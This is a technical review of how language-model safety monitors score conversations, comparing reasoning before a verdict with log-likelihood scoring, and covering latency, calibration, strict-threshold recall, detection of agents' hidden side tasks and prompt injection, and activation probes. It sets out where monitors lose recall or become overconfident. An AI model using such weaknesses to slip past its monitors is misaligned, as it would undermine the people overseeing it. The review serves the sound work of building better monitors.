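The construction-site message resembles the ordinary safety tests, because the danger is in the text and the monitor needs at most a short inference to see that the stakes are high. To judge the stock-price request in McKenzie and colleagues' data, however, the monitor has to connect it with what the conversation says about the model's role. A test set that mixes both kinds of conversation could easily show little average benefit from reasoning, even if reasoning helps with some of them.

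### What the switch costs in time

Sreedhar and colleagues measured an average of 0.019 seconds per sample without reasoning, on eight A100s running vLLM. Full reasoning, which averaged about 300 tokens, increased the time by 170.7%, to about 0.051 seconds. One-sentence reasoning, at about 15 tokens, increased it by 34.9%, to about 0.026 seconds.

Because the server batched the samples, these averages greatly understate the wait for a single verdict. At the single-request speed that Usami and colleagues measured, 300 tokens of reasoning take 3.6 seconds, while NVIDIA's classifier takes about 0.14 seconds to write a short verdict without reasoning. Full reasoning would make a single verdict take roughly 27 times as long. A one-sentence explanation would add only about 0.18 seconds, which many chat services could tolerate.

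Sreedhar and colleagues recommend that a classifier with both modes use the fast one by default and reason only when the operator has supplied an unusual policy. This suits services with fixed rules, because the operator knows in advance which policies are unusual, but it does not identify which individual conversations need more reasoning.

### Training can narrow or widen the gap

In the guard-model test, training with reasoning helped even when the classifier did not reason. On the ordinary safety tests, the version trained in both modes scored 0.847 without reasoning, while the version trained only on labels scored 0.832. The untuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.774. Most of the improvement came from training, and turning on reasoning afterwards added nothing.

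Martin and Roger found that training also transfers in the other direction, from scoring without reasoning to scoring with it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic conversations about cyberattacks, with a single "1" or "0" as the only training target. This raised AUROC with thinking from 0.84 to 0.94. After one-token training, the model's reasoning mentioned the side task in nearly all of the eight runs, and the model gave higher scores when it detected one. Scores for harmless transcripts also rose a little but stayed well below 50.

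The one-token score improved too. On agent transcripts from environments the monitor had not seen, training on cyberattacks produced 75% of the improvement that Martin and Roger got from training directly on agent transcripts. An operator without labelled agent transcripts could therefore get much of the benefit from a related dataset.

Another experiment suggests that training can give a fast monitor some of the benefit of reasoning. Martin and Roger had the model label a dataset with thinking switched on, then trained it to predict those labels in one token. They repeated the process with the improved model, and after five rounds it approached the performance of a model trained on the true labels, which it had never seen. This suits real-time monitoring because the slow reasoning happens before deployment and the live monitor needs only one pass. The method still requires a large set of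 suitable transcripts, and the model could learn its own systematic mistakes.

This kind of training has side effects that matter for prompted monitors. A model trained on harm classification kept answering whether the request was harmful, even when the question was changed to "Is the user French?" A monitor trained to detect only cyberattacks also flagged chemical harms and misinformation. Further training on general instructions largely corrected both problems but slightly reduced accuracy on the original task.

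Some models, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, are a poor choice for log-likelihood scoring without training because their developers designed them to reason before every answer. When Martin and Roger forced GPT-OSS-20B to answer immediately, its scores before training were close to chance or below it. Training on one-token answers raised them considerably. Without that training, a comparison on this model would make reasoning look essential, but much of the gap would come from an answer format the model does not normally use.

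### Are the two conditions really different?

*Thinking Inertia* (2026) distinguishes three ways to turn reasoning off: turning off a model's built-in thinking mode, telling it not to explain, and writing the start of its answer for it. A model with thinking mode off can still reason in its ordinary output, especially if the prompt encourages it.

These comparisons exclude reasoning fairly well from the conditions meant to lack it. Martin and Roger read only one token, Pramod and colleagues set a limit of 30 tokens, and Sreedhar and colleagues trained their classifier to answer directly. The conditions with reasoning differ more. Martin and Roger used Qwen3's built-in thinking mode, while Pramod and colleagues turned that mode off in Qwen3.6, which reasoned only because it was prompted to. Built-in thinking may well be more useful than prompted reasoning, which could explain part of the disagreement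 between the two studies, but their tasks and model versions also differ.

Pramod and colleagues tested Qwen3.6's built-in thinking mode, where a technical fault looked like a failure of reasoning. With the plain instruction, AUROC was 0.967 with thinking off and exactly 0.500 with thinking on. In the second case, the model spent its whole output allowance on a preamble and never wrote a score, so the program assigned the lowest value. The number of different scores fell from 303 to 10. Pramod and colleagues recommend reporting that number next to AUROC, because a sudden collapse reveals the fault without labelled data.

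### Model size

If reasoning helped weaker models more, that would explain why Gemma 4, with 4 billion active parameters, improved with it and Qwen3.6 got worse. It would also fit McKenzie and colleagues' finding that reasoning helped Gemma-3-12B but not Llama-3.3-70B. But Llama-3.1-8B did not clearly improve, and both 1-billion-parameter models did much worse. Perhaps reasoning helps only monitors that are large enough to reason coherently but too weak to do well without it.

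Model family explains these results as well as model size does, as it did for the results of McKenzie and colleagues alone. Gemma 4 improved with reasoning, like the two larger Gemma 3 models, while Qwen3.6 got a little worse. A convincing test would run several sizes of model from one family on the same transcripts with matched prompts. Martin and Roger's figures for thinking are for Qwen3-8B, so they do not show whether the advantage of reasoning shrinks in larger models.

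Small models have at least become better at returning a score after brief reasoning. Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, wrote two or three sentences about each decomposition transcript as it unfolded and reached an AUROC of 0.941 on the main set of attacks. The smallest models tested by McKenzie and colleagues stayed below 0.6 with reasoning. The tasks differ, and invalid outputs affected the newer result less because the test averaged five answers per message and used the highest score in the transcript. Many individual answers could have failed without changing the result much, but 0.941 would be hard to reach if most of them had.

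### What written verdicts reveal about token probabilities

The two tests with written verdicts still give some evidence about log-likelihood scoring. In the test by Sreedhar and colleagues, the classifier without reasoning had to choose one of two labels. A log-likelihood score from the same classifier, with a threshold of 0.5, would usually select the same label, except when random sampling picked the less probable one. The finding that reasoning adds nothing on ordinary content should therefore hold for log-likelihood scoring at that threshold. But F1 at that threshold cannot show which method ranks conversations better or performs better at a stricter threshold.

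Pramod and colleagues averaged five written probabilities. With enough samples, this average would approach the probability-weighted mean of all the numbers the model might write. A program could also calculate that mean from the token probabilities, so the plain monitor was closer to log-likelihood scoring than a single written verdict would be. The two methods still measure different things, because the probability of harm a model writes need not match the probability it assigns to the word "yes".

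Pramod and colleagues also tested two trained safety classifiers, using the probability of the "unsafe" label as the score. On the main set of decomposition attacks, Llama Guard 4 (12B parameters) reached an AUROC of 0.913 with its standard categories and 0.928 with a policy written for the test. Qwen3Guard (8B) reached 0.897. Qwen3.5-9B, a general model of similar size, reached 0.957 when it read the whole conversation and wrote two or three sentences before its score.

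The gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone, because the models, their training and their prompts all differed. The gap was much wider for prompt injection, where Qwen3Guard fell to 0.634 and Qwen3.5-9B reached 0.959 when asked about the agent's action. Qwen3Guard's fixed categories do not include an agent obeying instructions from someone other than its user, so it had no suitable label for the attack. A fair test would ask Qwen3.5-9B the same question about the agent's action and compare its probabilities of "yes" and "no" with the score it writes after reasoning.

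## How far the scores can be trusted

Most conversations that a monitor reads are harmless, so even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false flags than correct ones. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags half of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 conversations, it correctly flags 50 and wrongly flags 999, so about 95% of its flags are false.

If π is the share of harmful conversations, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, then

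share of flags that are correct = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

When harm is this rare, reducing false positives raises the share of correct flags more than catching more cases does. If the monitor caught every harmful conversation, only 9% of its flags would be correct. If it still caught half but flagged only 0.1% of harmless conversations, 33% would be correct. An operator can make that second change only if the monitor's scores separate the riskiest conversations from the suspicious ones.

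### What a yes-or-no verdict leaves out

With a graded score, the operator can raise the threshold until the number of false flags is acceptable, but a yes-or-no verdict offers only one fixed pair of detection and false-flag rates. In *Reasoning's Razor*, an Apple study, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B safety classifier that reasoned before its verdict caught 76.9% of unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. If 1 in 1,000 conversations were harmful, those rates would produce about 77 correct flags and 15,285 false ones per 100,000 conversations.

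An operator with only these verdicts could reach a 1% false-positive rate by keeping one in every 15.3 flags at random, but the true-positive rate would then be 5.0%. When the Apple team used the probability of the "unsafe" label as a score, the same classifier's true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

### Reasoning raises accuracy and lowers recall at strict thresholds

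The Apple team studied two tasks. In safety detection, a model classifies a user's prompt or an assistant's response as safe or unsafe. In hallucination detection, it takes a question, a retrieved text and an answer, and classifies the answer as supported or unsupported by the text. The models included five ordinary ones with 1 to 32 billion parameters, three trained to reason at length, and three fine-tuned classifiers.

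The team ran each model with and without reasoning and took the score from token probabilities in both cases. Without reasoning, a program added the opening of an answer field to the prompt and compared the probabilities of the two labels, which is log-likelihood scoring. With reasoning, the program did the same after the model had written its reasoning. Martin and Roger's monitor instead writes a score from 0 to 100 after it reasons.

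Six of the results, in percent, show the pattern. "Recall" is the true-positive rate. Each cell gives the figure with reasoning, then the figure without it.

| Model | Task | Accuracy | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | Safety | 80.6 / 76.9 | 13.8 / 40.0 | 46.0 / 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Safety | 81.8 / 80.5 | 24.1 / 36.1 | 57.8 / 62.5 |
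| QwQ-32B | Safety | 80.6 / 80.4 | 8.1 / 31.7 | 40.2 / 59.1 |
| Lynx-8B | Hallucination | 83.0 / 71.9 | 35.4 / 46.5 | 60.5 / 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Hallucination | 83.8 / 81.7 | 32.6 / 51.0 | 65.4 / 64.1 |
| QwQ-32B | Hallucination | 85.8 / 81.4 | 39.2 / 51.8 | 69.1 / 65.6 |

QwQ-32B is trained to reason, and Lynx-8B is a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned to detect hallucinations. The paper's second warning about accuracy also concerns Lynx-8B. With reasoning, it wrongly flagged 17.3% of faithful answers under greedy decoding, which always picks the more probable label.

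The paper contains 19 such comparisons, each averaged over several datasets. Reasoning raised accuracy in 16 of them but lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate in all 19. This disadvantage shrinks as the allowed false-positive rate rises, at a speed that depends on the task. At 5%, reasoning still lowered recall in all nine safety comparisons but raised it in five of the ten hallucination comparisons. At 15%, it raised recall in eight of those ten.

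AUROC was higher without reasoning in seven of the nine safety comparisons, and higher with reasoning in seven of the ten hallucination comparisons. The results on hidden side tasks and ordinary harmful content split in a similar way. Checking an answer against a document takes several steps, while recognising an unsafe request often takes one.

The opposite can happen on individual datasets. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of hallucinations at a 1% false-positive rate with reasoning and only 26.6% without. With reasoning, it wrongly flagged only 2.4% of faithful answers at the original threshold, so a small increase was enough to reach 1%.

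The figures probably overstate how well both modes would perform in practice, because the team measured recall at a separate threshold for each dataset. An operator normally sets one threshold for all traffic.

### How a more accurate model can be harder to threshold

Reasoning removes many errors. Without it, the ordinary Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. With it, the model cleared 705 of these but wrongly flagged 63 others, for a total of 453.

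The remaining errors are a problem because they have very high scores. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 safe texts score 0.999. A 1% limit on false flags allows only ten, so the threshold has to be above 0.999, and the monitor misses every unsafe text that scores 0.999 or less. If the same 20 errors had scores around 0.6, a threshold of 0.7 would remove them and keep most of the correct high-scoring flags.

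The Apple team tracked this process through the reasoning by stopping the model after each token, adding the opening of the answer field and reading the probabilities of the labels. For one safe message, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start to 99% by the end. The average over all the false positives also rose steadily towards 100%. Without reasoning, the fine-tuned safety classifier gave more scores between 0.3 and 0.7, and its errors were less confident.

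### Why the label's probability no longer shows doubt

Consider the construction-site message again. Suppose a monitor reasons about it many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. In 70% of the runs, it concludes that people on the site could be hurt, and then gives "high" a probability of 0.999. In the other 30%, it concludes that the sender is only venting, and gives "high" a probability of 0.001. The overall probability that a run ends in "high" is

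P(high | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(high | x, r)

where x is the message and r is one possible chain of reasoning. Here the sum is 0.70 × 0.999 + 0.30 × 0.001, or about 0.70. A program that reads the label's probability after a single run sees either 0.999 or 0.001, never 0.70. The doubt lies in which reasoning the model writes, and by the time it reaches the label, that choice is in the past.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this implicit answer conditioning. They measured how well various confidence scores ranked correct answers above wrong ones in models that answer questions about images. Scores based on the answer's token probabilities often did best without reasoning. With reasoning, they became worse at ranking even when the answers became more accurate, and the same happened in a model trained to reason. Reasoning length does not explain this, since longer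 reasoning went with lower confidence on average.

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) illustrates how extreme the effect can be. In its test, a language model checked claims against evidence, wrote out its reasoning, and then chose between "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" and "not enough information". Over 279 responses from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the median probability of the chosen verdict was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. In 57 cases the model chose "supports" or "refutes" although the dataset's label was "conflicting", and "conflicting" was not among the 20 most probable tokens in any of them.

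A model may have noticed the conflict despite these probabilities. Xu asked two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, about the same evidence in a fresh conversation. Each identified both sides in about two thirds of the cases where it had wrongly chosen one. A monitor could likewise recognise signs that a message is harmless, yet label it harmful with a probability that reflects no doubt.

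The effect appears in older models too. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven models a general knowledge test of more than 15,000 questions. All seven were more confident after reasoning, and their confidence rose more when the answer was wrong. Expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose for five of the models. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.11 to 0.28.

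For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, calibration error fell with reasoning, but mainly because their answers improved. When Fu and colleagues looked only at questions where a model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, the error rose with reasoning for all seven models.

The probability after reasoning is sometimes useful. Fu and colleagues describe one wrong answer, reached through coherent but mistaken reasoning, that had a probability of 94%, while answers reached through correct reasoning had probabilities above 99%. Such a difference could help rank cases, but it leaves the operator a very narrow range for setting a threshold.

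### What several samples recover, and what they cost

Averaging over several runs estimates the 0.70 directly. Welch and colleagues found that agreement between ten sampled answers was still a reliable sign of correctness when models used reasoning, and often a better one than without it. Martin and Roger likewise found that several runs improve detection of side tasks.

The program has to average the probability of the same label across runs, not each run's confidence in its own answer. In the construction-site example, every run is 99.9% sure of its own verdict, so averaging those confidences would give 0.999 even though the runs disagree. Welch and colleagues point out that one common uncertainty measure has this weakness because it adds up the probabilities within each sample without comparing the answers.

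The estimate is rough when there are few runs. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/k) for k runs, where p is the true share of runs that end in "high". With p = 0.7, this is 0.20 for five runs, 0.14 for ten and 0.05 for a hundred. Ten runs also allow only eleven different scores, so many conversations can tie. If 2% of harmless conversations receive "high" in all ten runs, any threshold that flags conversations at all has a false-positive rate of at least 2%, and a target of 1% can't be met. Ties are less common if the model writes a score from 0 to 100 in each run and these scores are averaged.

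Averaging the scores from ten runs mostly adds computation rather than delay if the runs are batched. But averaging doesn't correct a mistake the monitor makes every time, such as classifying a joke as a threat.

*Reasoning's Razor* compares scores from single reasoned runs with direct scores, so it does not show whether averaging ten reasoned runs would match log-likelihood scoring at a 1% false-positive rate.

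### Asking for a number instead

A model can also state its confidence in writing. The Apple team had QwQ-32B give a safety label and a confidence from 0 to 100, then compared the written number with the token probabilities from the same prompt. Average recall at a 1% false-positive rate was as follows.

| Score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 30.6% | 16.8% |
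| Written confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Without reasoning, the token score was far better than the written score. Reasoning made the token score worse and the written score better, so the token score was then only slightly ahead. On this evidence from one model, Martin and Roger therefore lose little by using a written score after reasoning instead of the label's probability at that point.

At the strict threshold, the written score had zero recall on five of the nine datasets without reasoning and on four with it. Yet the two kinds of score ranked the texts similarly, with average rank correlations of 0.86 without reasoning and 0.81 with it. The Apple team attribute the zero recall to the small number of different values that the model writes. If 3% of safe texts receive the highest score, 95, then a threshold that includes 95 gives a false-positive rate of 3%, and a higher threshold flags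 nothing.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 settings. The reasoning models' calibration also improved as they reasoned, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to habits such as trying alternatives and backtracking.

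The measurements differ, so this does not necessarily contradict the findings about saturation. Yoon and colleagues studied the confidence that models express, and a model can account for doubts in its reasoning when it writes a number. The label's probability only shows how predictable the label is after that reasoning. Even a monitor that is well calibrated on average may not separate the riskiest 1% from the rest.

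Confidence values can also be similar for wrong and correct verdicts. In Xu's main test, a panel of three judges returned an average confidence of 0.902 when it wrongly chose one side of conflicting evidence, and 0.933 when it correctly chose a side. The difference was statistically clear, but no threshold Xu tested removed the wrong verdicts without also removing many correct ones.

### Combining the two modes

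As a remedy, the Apple team recommends averaging the scores with and without reasoning, giving each equal weight. Suppose two messages both score 0.99 after reasoning, but 0.35 and 0.85 without it. Their averages are 0.67 and 0.92, so including the score without reasoning restores a difference that reasoning had removed.

On CovidQA, averaging the reasoning and log-likelihood scores raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-positive rate to 79.2%, above either mode alone. The gains were less consistent on the safety datasets, where the average beat reasoning alone for all five ordinary models but beat log-likelihood scoring alone for only three, and by no more than 1.3 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-32B, recall fell from 36.1% with log-likelihood scoring alone to 33.0% with the average. For safety monitoring, averaging offers little benefit over log-likelihood scoring and adds the full delay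 of reasoning.

The team also tried telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, this raised the recall of QwQ-32B with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% at a 1% false-positive rate. The recall of K2-Think, another reasoning model, rose from 35.9% to 55.0%. The instruction takes almost no extra computation, so it is worth trying on any monitor that has to reason. Log-likelihood scoring still performed better overall.

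### A preference for one label or position

With log-likelihood scoring, a model may be biased towards one answer before it processes the message, because the word is common in its training data or because the prompt mentions harm many times. It may also be biased towards whichever option appears first, or towards the letter "A".

In the one-token example from the first section, the construction-site message gave P(1) = 0.60 and P(0) = 0.20, which is a score of 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1 for "1". Suppose the program replaces the message with the neutral text "N/A" and the model still gives P(1) = 0.50 and P(0) = 0.25. The odds for "1" are then 2 to 1 without any evidence. Contextual calibration corrects for this by dividing the message's odds by the neutral text's odds. Here, 3 divided by 2 gives odds of 1.5, or a corrected score of 0.60. The method requires one extra pass per prompt, and the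 program can reuse the result for every conversation.

A preference for one answer that is equally strong on every message multiplies all the odds by the same factor. This preserves the ranking of the messages, so AUROC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate stay the same. The preference does matter if the operator uses 0.5 as the threshold or reads the score as a probability.

A preference that varies between messages does change the ranking, and the correction from "N/A" cannot remove it. If the preference is for a position, the program can score each message twice, with the options in opposite orders, and average the log-odds. Suppose the log-odds for "high" are 1.5 when it is option A and 0.3 when it is option B. Their average is 0.9, which corresponds to a score of 0.71, and the model's preference for A shifts the log-odds by 0.6 in each order. Wang and colleagues also run each pair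 in both orders and average the results when their models compare two responses. Scoring each message twice doubles the number of passes, but a cache saves most of the computation in the second pass if the options come after the conversation.

Training also helps. Martin and Roger fine-tuned monitors to answer "1" or "0" and then asked for "yes" or "no" instead. The switch did not change performance, and answers in the two formats were more consistent than before training. An operator who uses an untrained model should therefore compare at least two pairs of labels on the same conversations, since large disagreements suggest the labels affect the score.

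### Probability split among synonyms

A model can split the probability of one answer among several ways of writing it, a problem researchers call surface form competition. Suppose that, when asked whether a message is dangerous, a model gives "Yes" 0.30, "yes" 0.15 and "YES" 0.05, but "No" 0.35 and "no" 0.02. A program that compares only "Yes" and "No" gets 0.30 / 0.65 = 0.46 and classifies the message as harmless. If it adds up the variants, it gets 0.50 / 0.87 = 0.57 and classifies the message as dangerous.

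Gulati and Wunder add up the probabilities of variants in spelling and capitalization, which works well. This works less well for whole phrases, because nobody can list every way to say that the stakes are high. A prompt that names the exact labels leaves less probability for other wordings. Dividing the answer's probability by its probability after a neutral text also helps, because a phrase that is rare in general is rare there too.

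Commercial interfaces can make the sum incomplete by returning only the most probable tokens. Gulati and Wunder mention one that returns only 20, and Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, met the same limit with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. If "no" is missing from the list, its exact probability is unknown, but it is at most that of the twentieth token. This hardly matters if that token has a probability of 0.0001. But if neither label is on the list, there is no score, so log-likelihood scoring is guaranteed to return one only with full access to the probabilities.

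### Answers of unequal length

Log-likelihood scoring tends to favour short answers, and dividing by the number of tokens can reverse the result.

Suppose the candidates are "unsafe", a single token with log-probability −1.2, and "safe for all users", four tokens with log-probabilities −0.9, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.3. The sums are −1.2 and −1.8, which gives "unsafe" a score of 0.65. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens gives −1.2 and −0.45, and the score falls to 0.32.

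Dividing a label's summed log-likelihood by its length in tokens can overcorrect for length. The later words of a stock phrase are easy to predict once it has begun, so they raise the average without providing evidence about the message. The undivided sum has a clear meaning, because it is the log-probability of the exact wording, but that is not quite what the operator wants to know. If every label is a single token, the sum and the average are the same, so there is no need to choose between them.

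### A first token that disagrees with the written answer

Scoring a single token assumes that the model's answer would begin with a label. If it would instead begin with "The", a line break or an apology, the full answer might reach a different verdict from the one the label probabilities suggest. Suppose a model gives "high" a probability of 0.06, "low" 0.03 and "The" 0.80. The score is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.03) = 0.67, but the model would usually answer that the stakes are low if nearly all its answers beginning with "The" say so.

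Xu had a related problem when trying to measure how close the four fact-checking verdicts were. The prompt asked for a single letter, but the letter was not always the first token. When it was, the next most likely tokens were mostly punctuation marks and fragments of text, and the other three letters had log-probabilities between −24 and −30. A log-probability of −24 is about one chance in 26 billion. Differences between probabilities this small may be a poor guide to the model's second choice of verdict.

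The usual remedy is to prefill the answer so that the model has only the label left to write. In the Apple team's tests, the two labels' probabilities then typically summed to nearly 1. If an interface does not allow prefilling, the model can write the required format itself, and the program can read the probabilities at the position where the verdict begins. In both cases, Zhang and colleagues' check of the labels' total probability shows whether the program read the right position.

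Another useful check is to have the model write out answers for a few hundred conversations and compare them with the scores. Frequent disagreement is a warning, but it does not show whether the answers or the scores are right.

The other tokens at the first position also carry information. Kainan and Zychlinski collected about 3,000 conversations that called for a refusal, a greeting, a reply to thanks or an ordinary answer. A simple classifier that used only the first token's log-probabilities identified the type with an accuracy of 97.4% to 99.8%. The classifier reached 99.4% even with log-probabilities from Gemma-3-1B, one of the models whose reasoning often failed as a monitor.

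In principle, a monitor could use the same pass to detect that the model was about to refuse, and mark the score as doubtful. However, a refusal to classify a message may be harder to detect than the refusals the researchers tested. Most of their refusal examples came from a collection of harmful prompts and the ordinary ones from a general instruction dataset, and the two were easy to tell apart. The researchers also labelled the examples by origin, not by what each model wrote.

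### Always, again and accurately

Whether a monitor's scores are reliable depends on what the operator needs. The operator may need a score for every conversation, the same score when the monitor rereads a conversation, or scores that match real frequencies.

If all the token probabilities are available, log-likelihood scoring is clearly better than a chain-of-thought classifier at returning a score for every conversation, because the classifier can fail to reach a verdict.

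Log-likelihood scoring is also more repeatable, because it involves no random choice. Small numerical differences between machines can shift a probability, for example from 0.750 to 0.751, but this rarely matters. In a chain-of-thought classifier, the same differences can change which of two almost equally likely words is chosen early in the reasoning. Everything after that word may then change, including the verdict.

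This can happen even if the program always picks the most probable token. Xu ran gpt-oss-120b on two hosting services with identical prompts and no random sampling, and the verdicts differed in 62 of 279 cases (22%). In 28 of these, a one-sided verdict on the first service became "conflicting" on the second, and only 5 changed the other way. The test involved one model and two services, so it does not show how large the effect usually is. Xu also did not run log-likelihood scoring on both services. An operator who changes hosts should still measure the false-positive rate again.

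Repeatable scores can still depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, as they did for McKenzie and colleagues.

Neither chain-of-thought nor log-likelihood prompting gives well-calibrated scores by default. Without reasoning, the models tested by Fu and colleagues had calibration errors between 0.11 and 0.31, and most of McKenzie and colleagues' prompted baselines were also poorly calibrated. Reasoning usually makes the label's probability less well calibrated, though it may improve the calibration of the confidence a model states in writing.

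An operator who has labelled conversations can correct the scores afterwards. A common method is to take the log-odds s of each score and fit two numbers, a and b, so that 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b))) matches the observed frequencies. If a is positive, the ranking does not change, so the correction repairs calibration but cannot recover recall that a monitor has lost at strict thresholds.

The labelled conversations also have to reflect how rare harm is. Suppose a score of 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1, is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half of the conversations are harmful. If only 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful in real traffic, and both classes otherwise look the same as in the test, the odds fall to 3 to 999, and only 0.3% of conversations with that score are harmful. A conversation would need a score of 0.999 to have an even chance of being harmful. The useful threshold is therefore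 at the very top of the scale, where reasoning gives wrong and correct flags similar scores.

An operator who only wants to limit false flags doesn't need calibrated scores and can set the threshold using a sample of harmless traffic, but the sample has to be large. With 1,000 harmless conversations, the ten highest scores determine the threshold for a 1% limit, and the true rate can easily fall anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6% by chance alone. With 10,000, the range narrows to roughly 0.8% to 1.2%.

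## How research papers and deployed systems use the two methods

Recent papers on activation probes mostly compare them with prompted models that answer without reasoning, so their results apply mainly to the faster kind of prompted monitor. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe deployed monitors in which a fast model screens the traffic and a reasoning model re-examines what the fast one flags.

### The baselines in four papers

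McKenzie and colleagues used log-likelihood scoring as their main prompted baseline, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have done the same. OpenAI's *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) tested probes on a version of GPT-4o. Anthropic's *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) looked for ways to detect requests for help with biological weapons that need little computation. *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) compared its probes with a plain generated verdict.

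| Paper | Prompted model | Does it reason first? | How the researchers score it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Six open models | Not in the main comparison, only in an appendix | Probabilities of two fixed answers, AUROC | Estimated operations |
| Tillman and Mossing | GPT-4o | No | "Yes" compared with "No", AUROC | Discussed but not measured |
| Cunningham and colleagues | The largest model in the Claude 3 Sonnet family | No | Probability of "harmful", logAUC | Illustrative percentages of the main model's computation |
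| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | The prompt asks only for yes or no | Written verdict, accuracy | Formulas for the probes |

All four papers treat cost as an amount of computation, not as seconds per verdict.

### How the baseline changes a probe's rank

McKenzie and colleagues trained an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, on Llama-3.3-70B. It reached an average AUROC of 0.916. The next table shows the probe's lead over each prompted model, with a minus sign where it is behind. Two cells contain two values because the paper gives conflicting figures for those baselines.

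| Prompted model | Probe's lead over log-likelihood scoring | Probe's lead over chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.150 | 0.372 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.203 | 0.319 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 or 0.039 | 0.015 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.008 | −0.043 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.029 | −0.039 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.054 or −0.013 | −0.012 |

McKenzie and colleagues conclude that probes perform about as well as medium-sized prompted or fine-tuned models. This is fair for the models with 8 and 12 billion parameters when they use log-likelihood scoring. It holds only for Llama-3.1-8B when they use chain-of-thought prompting, because Gemma-3-12B is then clearly better than the probe.

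Their other main claim is that the probe needs about a million times less computation, and this hardly depends on which baseline it is compared with. The probe performs 16,384 operations per token, and Llama-3.1-8B performs about 16 billion. If Llama also wrote 200 tokens of reasoning about a 276-token conversation, the ratio would rise from 1 million to 1.7 million. Both ratios exclude the computation that produces the activations the probe reads.

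Probes do less well when compared with prompting the same model. On Gemma-3-27B, a probe scored 0.913 and prompting scored 0.945. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored 0.887 and prompting 0.877, which leads McKenzie and colleagues to suggest that probes may be especially valuable for small models. But the paper also gives a score of 0.916 for prompting Llama-3.1-8B. If that figure is correct, the probe scores about 0.03 lower than prompting on both models.

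The gap is wider at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best prompted model.

A probe can overtake a prompted model when it is also trained on labelled examples from the deployment setting. Adding 32 such examples to the synthetic training data improved the probe markedly, and with more it outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the prompted model used labelled data only to choose among four templates. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not fine-tune the language models on the same examples.

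### Prompted baselines inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Tillman and Mossing put their question before and after the text, ask for "Yes" or "No", and subtract the model's logit for "No" from its logit for "Yes". A logit is the raw score that a model converts into a probability. The difference between the two logits is the logarithm of the odds, so a difference of 1.1 means odds of about 3 to 1 for "Yes", or a normalised probability of about 0.75. The difference ranks texts in the same order as the normalised probability.

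The four test tasks were detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions, and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The prompted baseline was strong, but the probes could beat it with enough labelled data. Their lead was largest on the factual questions, where GPT-4o had to judge its own answers to questions from a collection chosen to be hard for it.

Tillman and Mossing call their estimates for prompting "likely pessimistic" because they spent little effort on the prompts and did not let the model reason. They expect reasoning would help the prompted baseline more than the probes. This is plausible for harassment and violence, but reasoning may help less with an obscure factual question if the model does not know the answer. Adding 1 to 32 worked examples to the prompt did not help on any task, and on harassment and violence more examples tended to make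 the results worse.

Their most data-efficient method combines a prompt with a probe. The program prompts the model with the question, then applies a trained classifier to the activations at the last token instead of comparing the likelihoods of "Yes" and "No". Its advantage over an ordinary last-token probe was largest when labelled examples were scarce. Cunningham and colleagues tried the same idea with about 70,000 training prompts and found no such advantage. Their probe with a question performed about as well as one that takes a running average of token scores, although they estimate that it uses 3% of the main model's computation, compared with 0.1% for the running-average probe. The large training set may explain the difference between the two papers' results.

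When an operator checks a conversation for several kinds of harm, putting the questions after the conversation reduces computation. Suppose the conversation has 1,000 tokens and each of ten questions has 50. If each question comes before the conversation, the model has to process the conversation ten times, for a total of 10,500 tokens. If the questions come after it, the model processes the conversation only once, for a total of 1,500 tokens. Tillman and Mossing found that probes with the question only at the end did almost as well as probes with it both before and after the conversation. They did not report the same comparison for the prompted baseline, so an operator who moves the question for log-likelihood scoring should check whether accuracy changes.

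Cunningham and colleagues' prompted baseline adds a question about harmful biological information, starts the model's answer with "The dialog was", and reads the model's probability that the dialogue is harmful. The prompt includes an instruction to review the whole dialogue carefully, but the model can't write out any reasoning before it answers.

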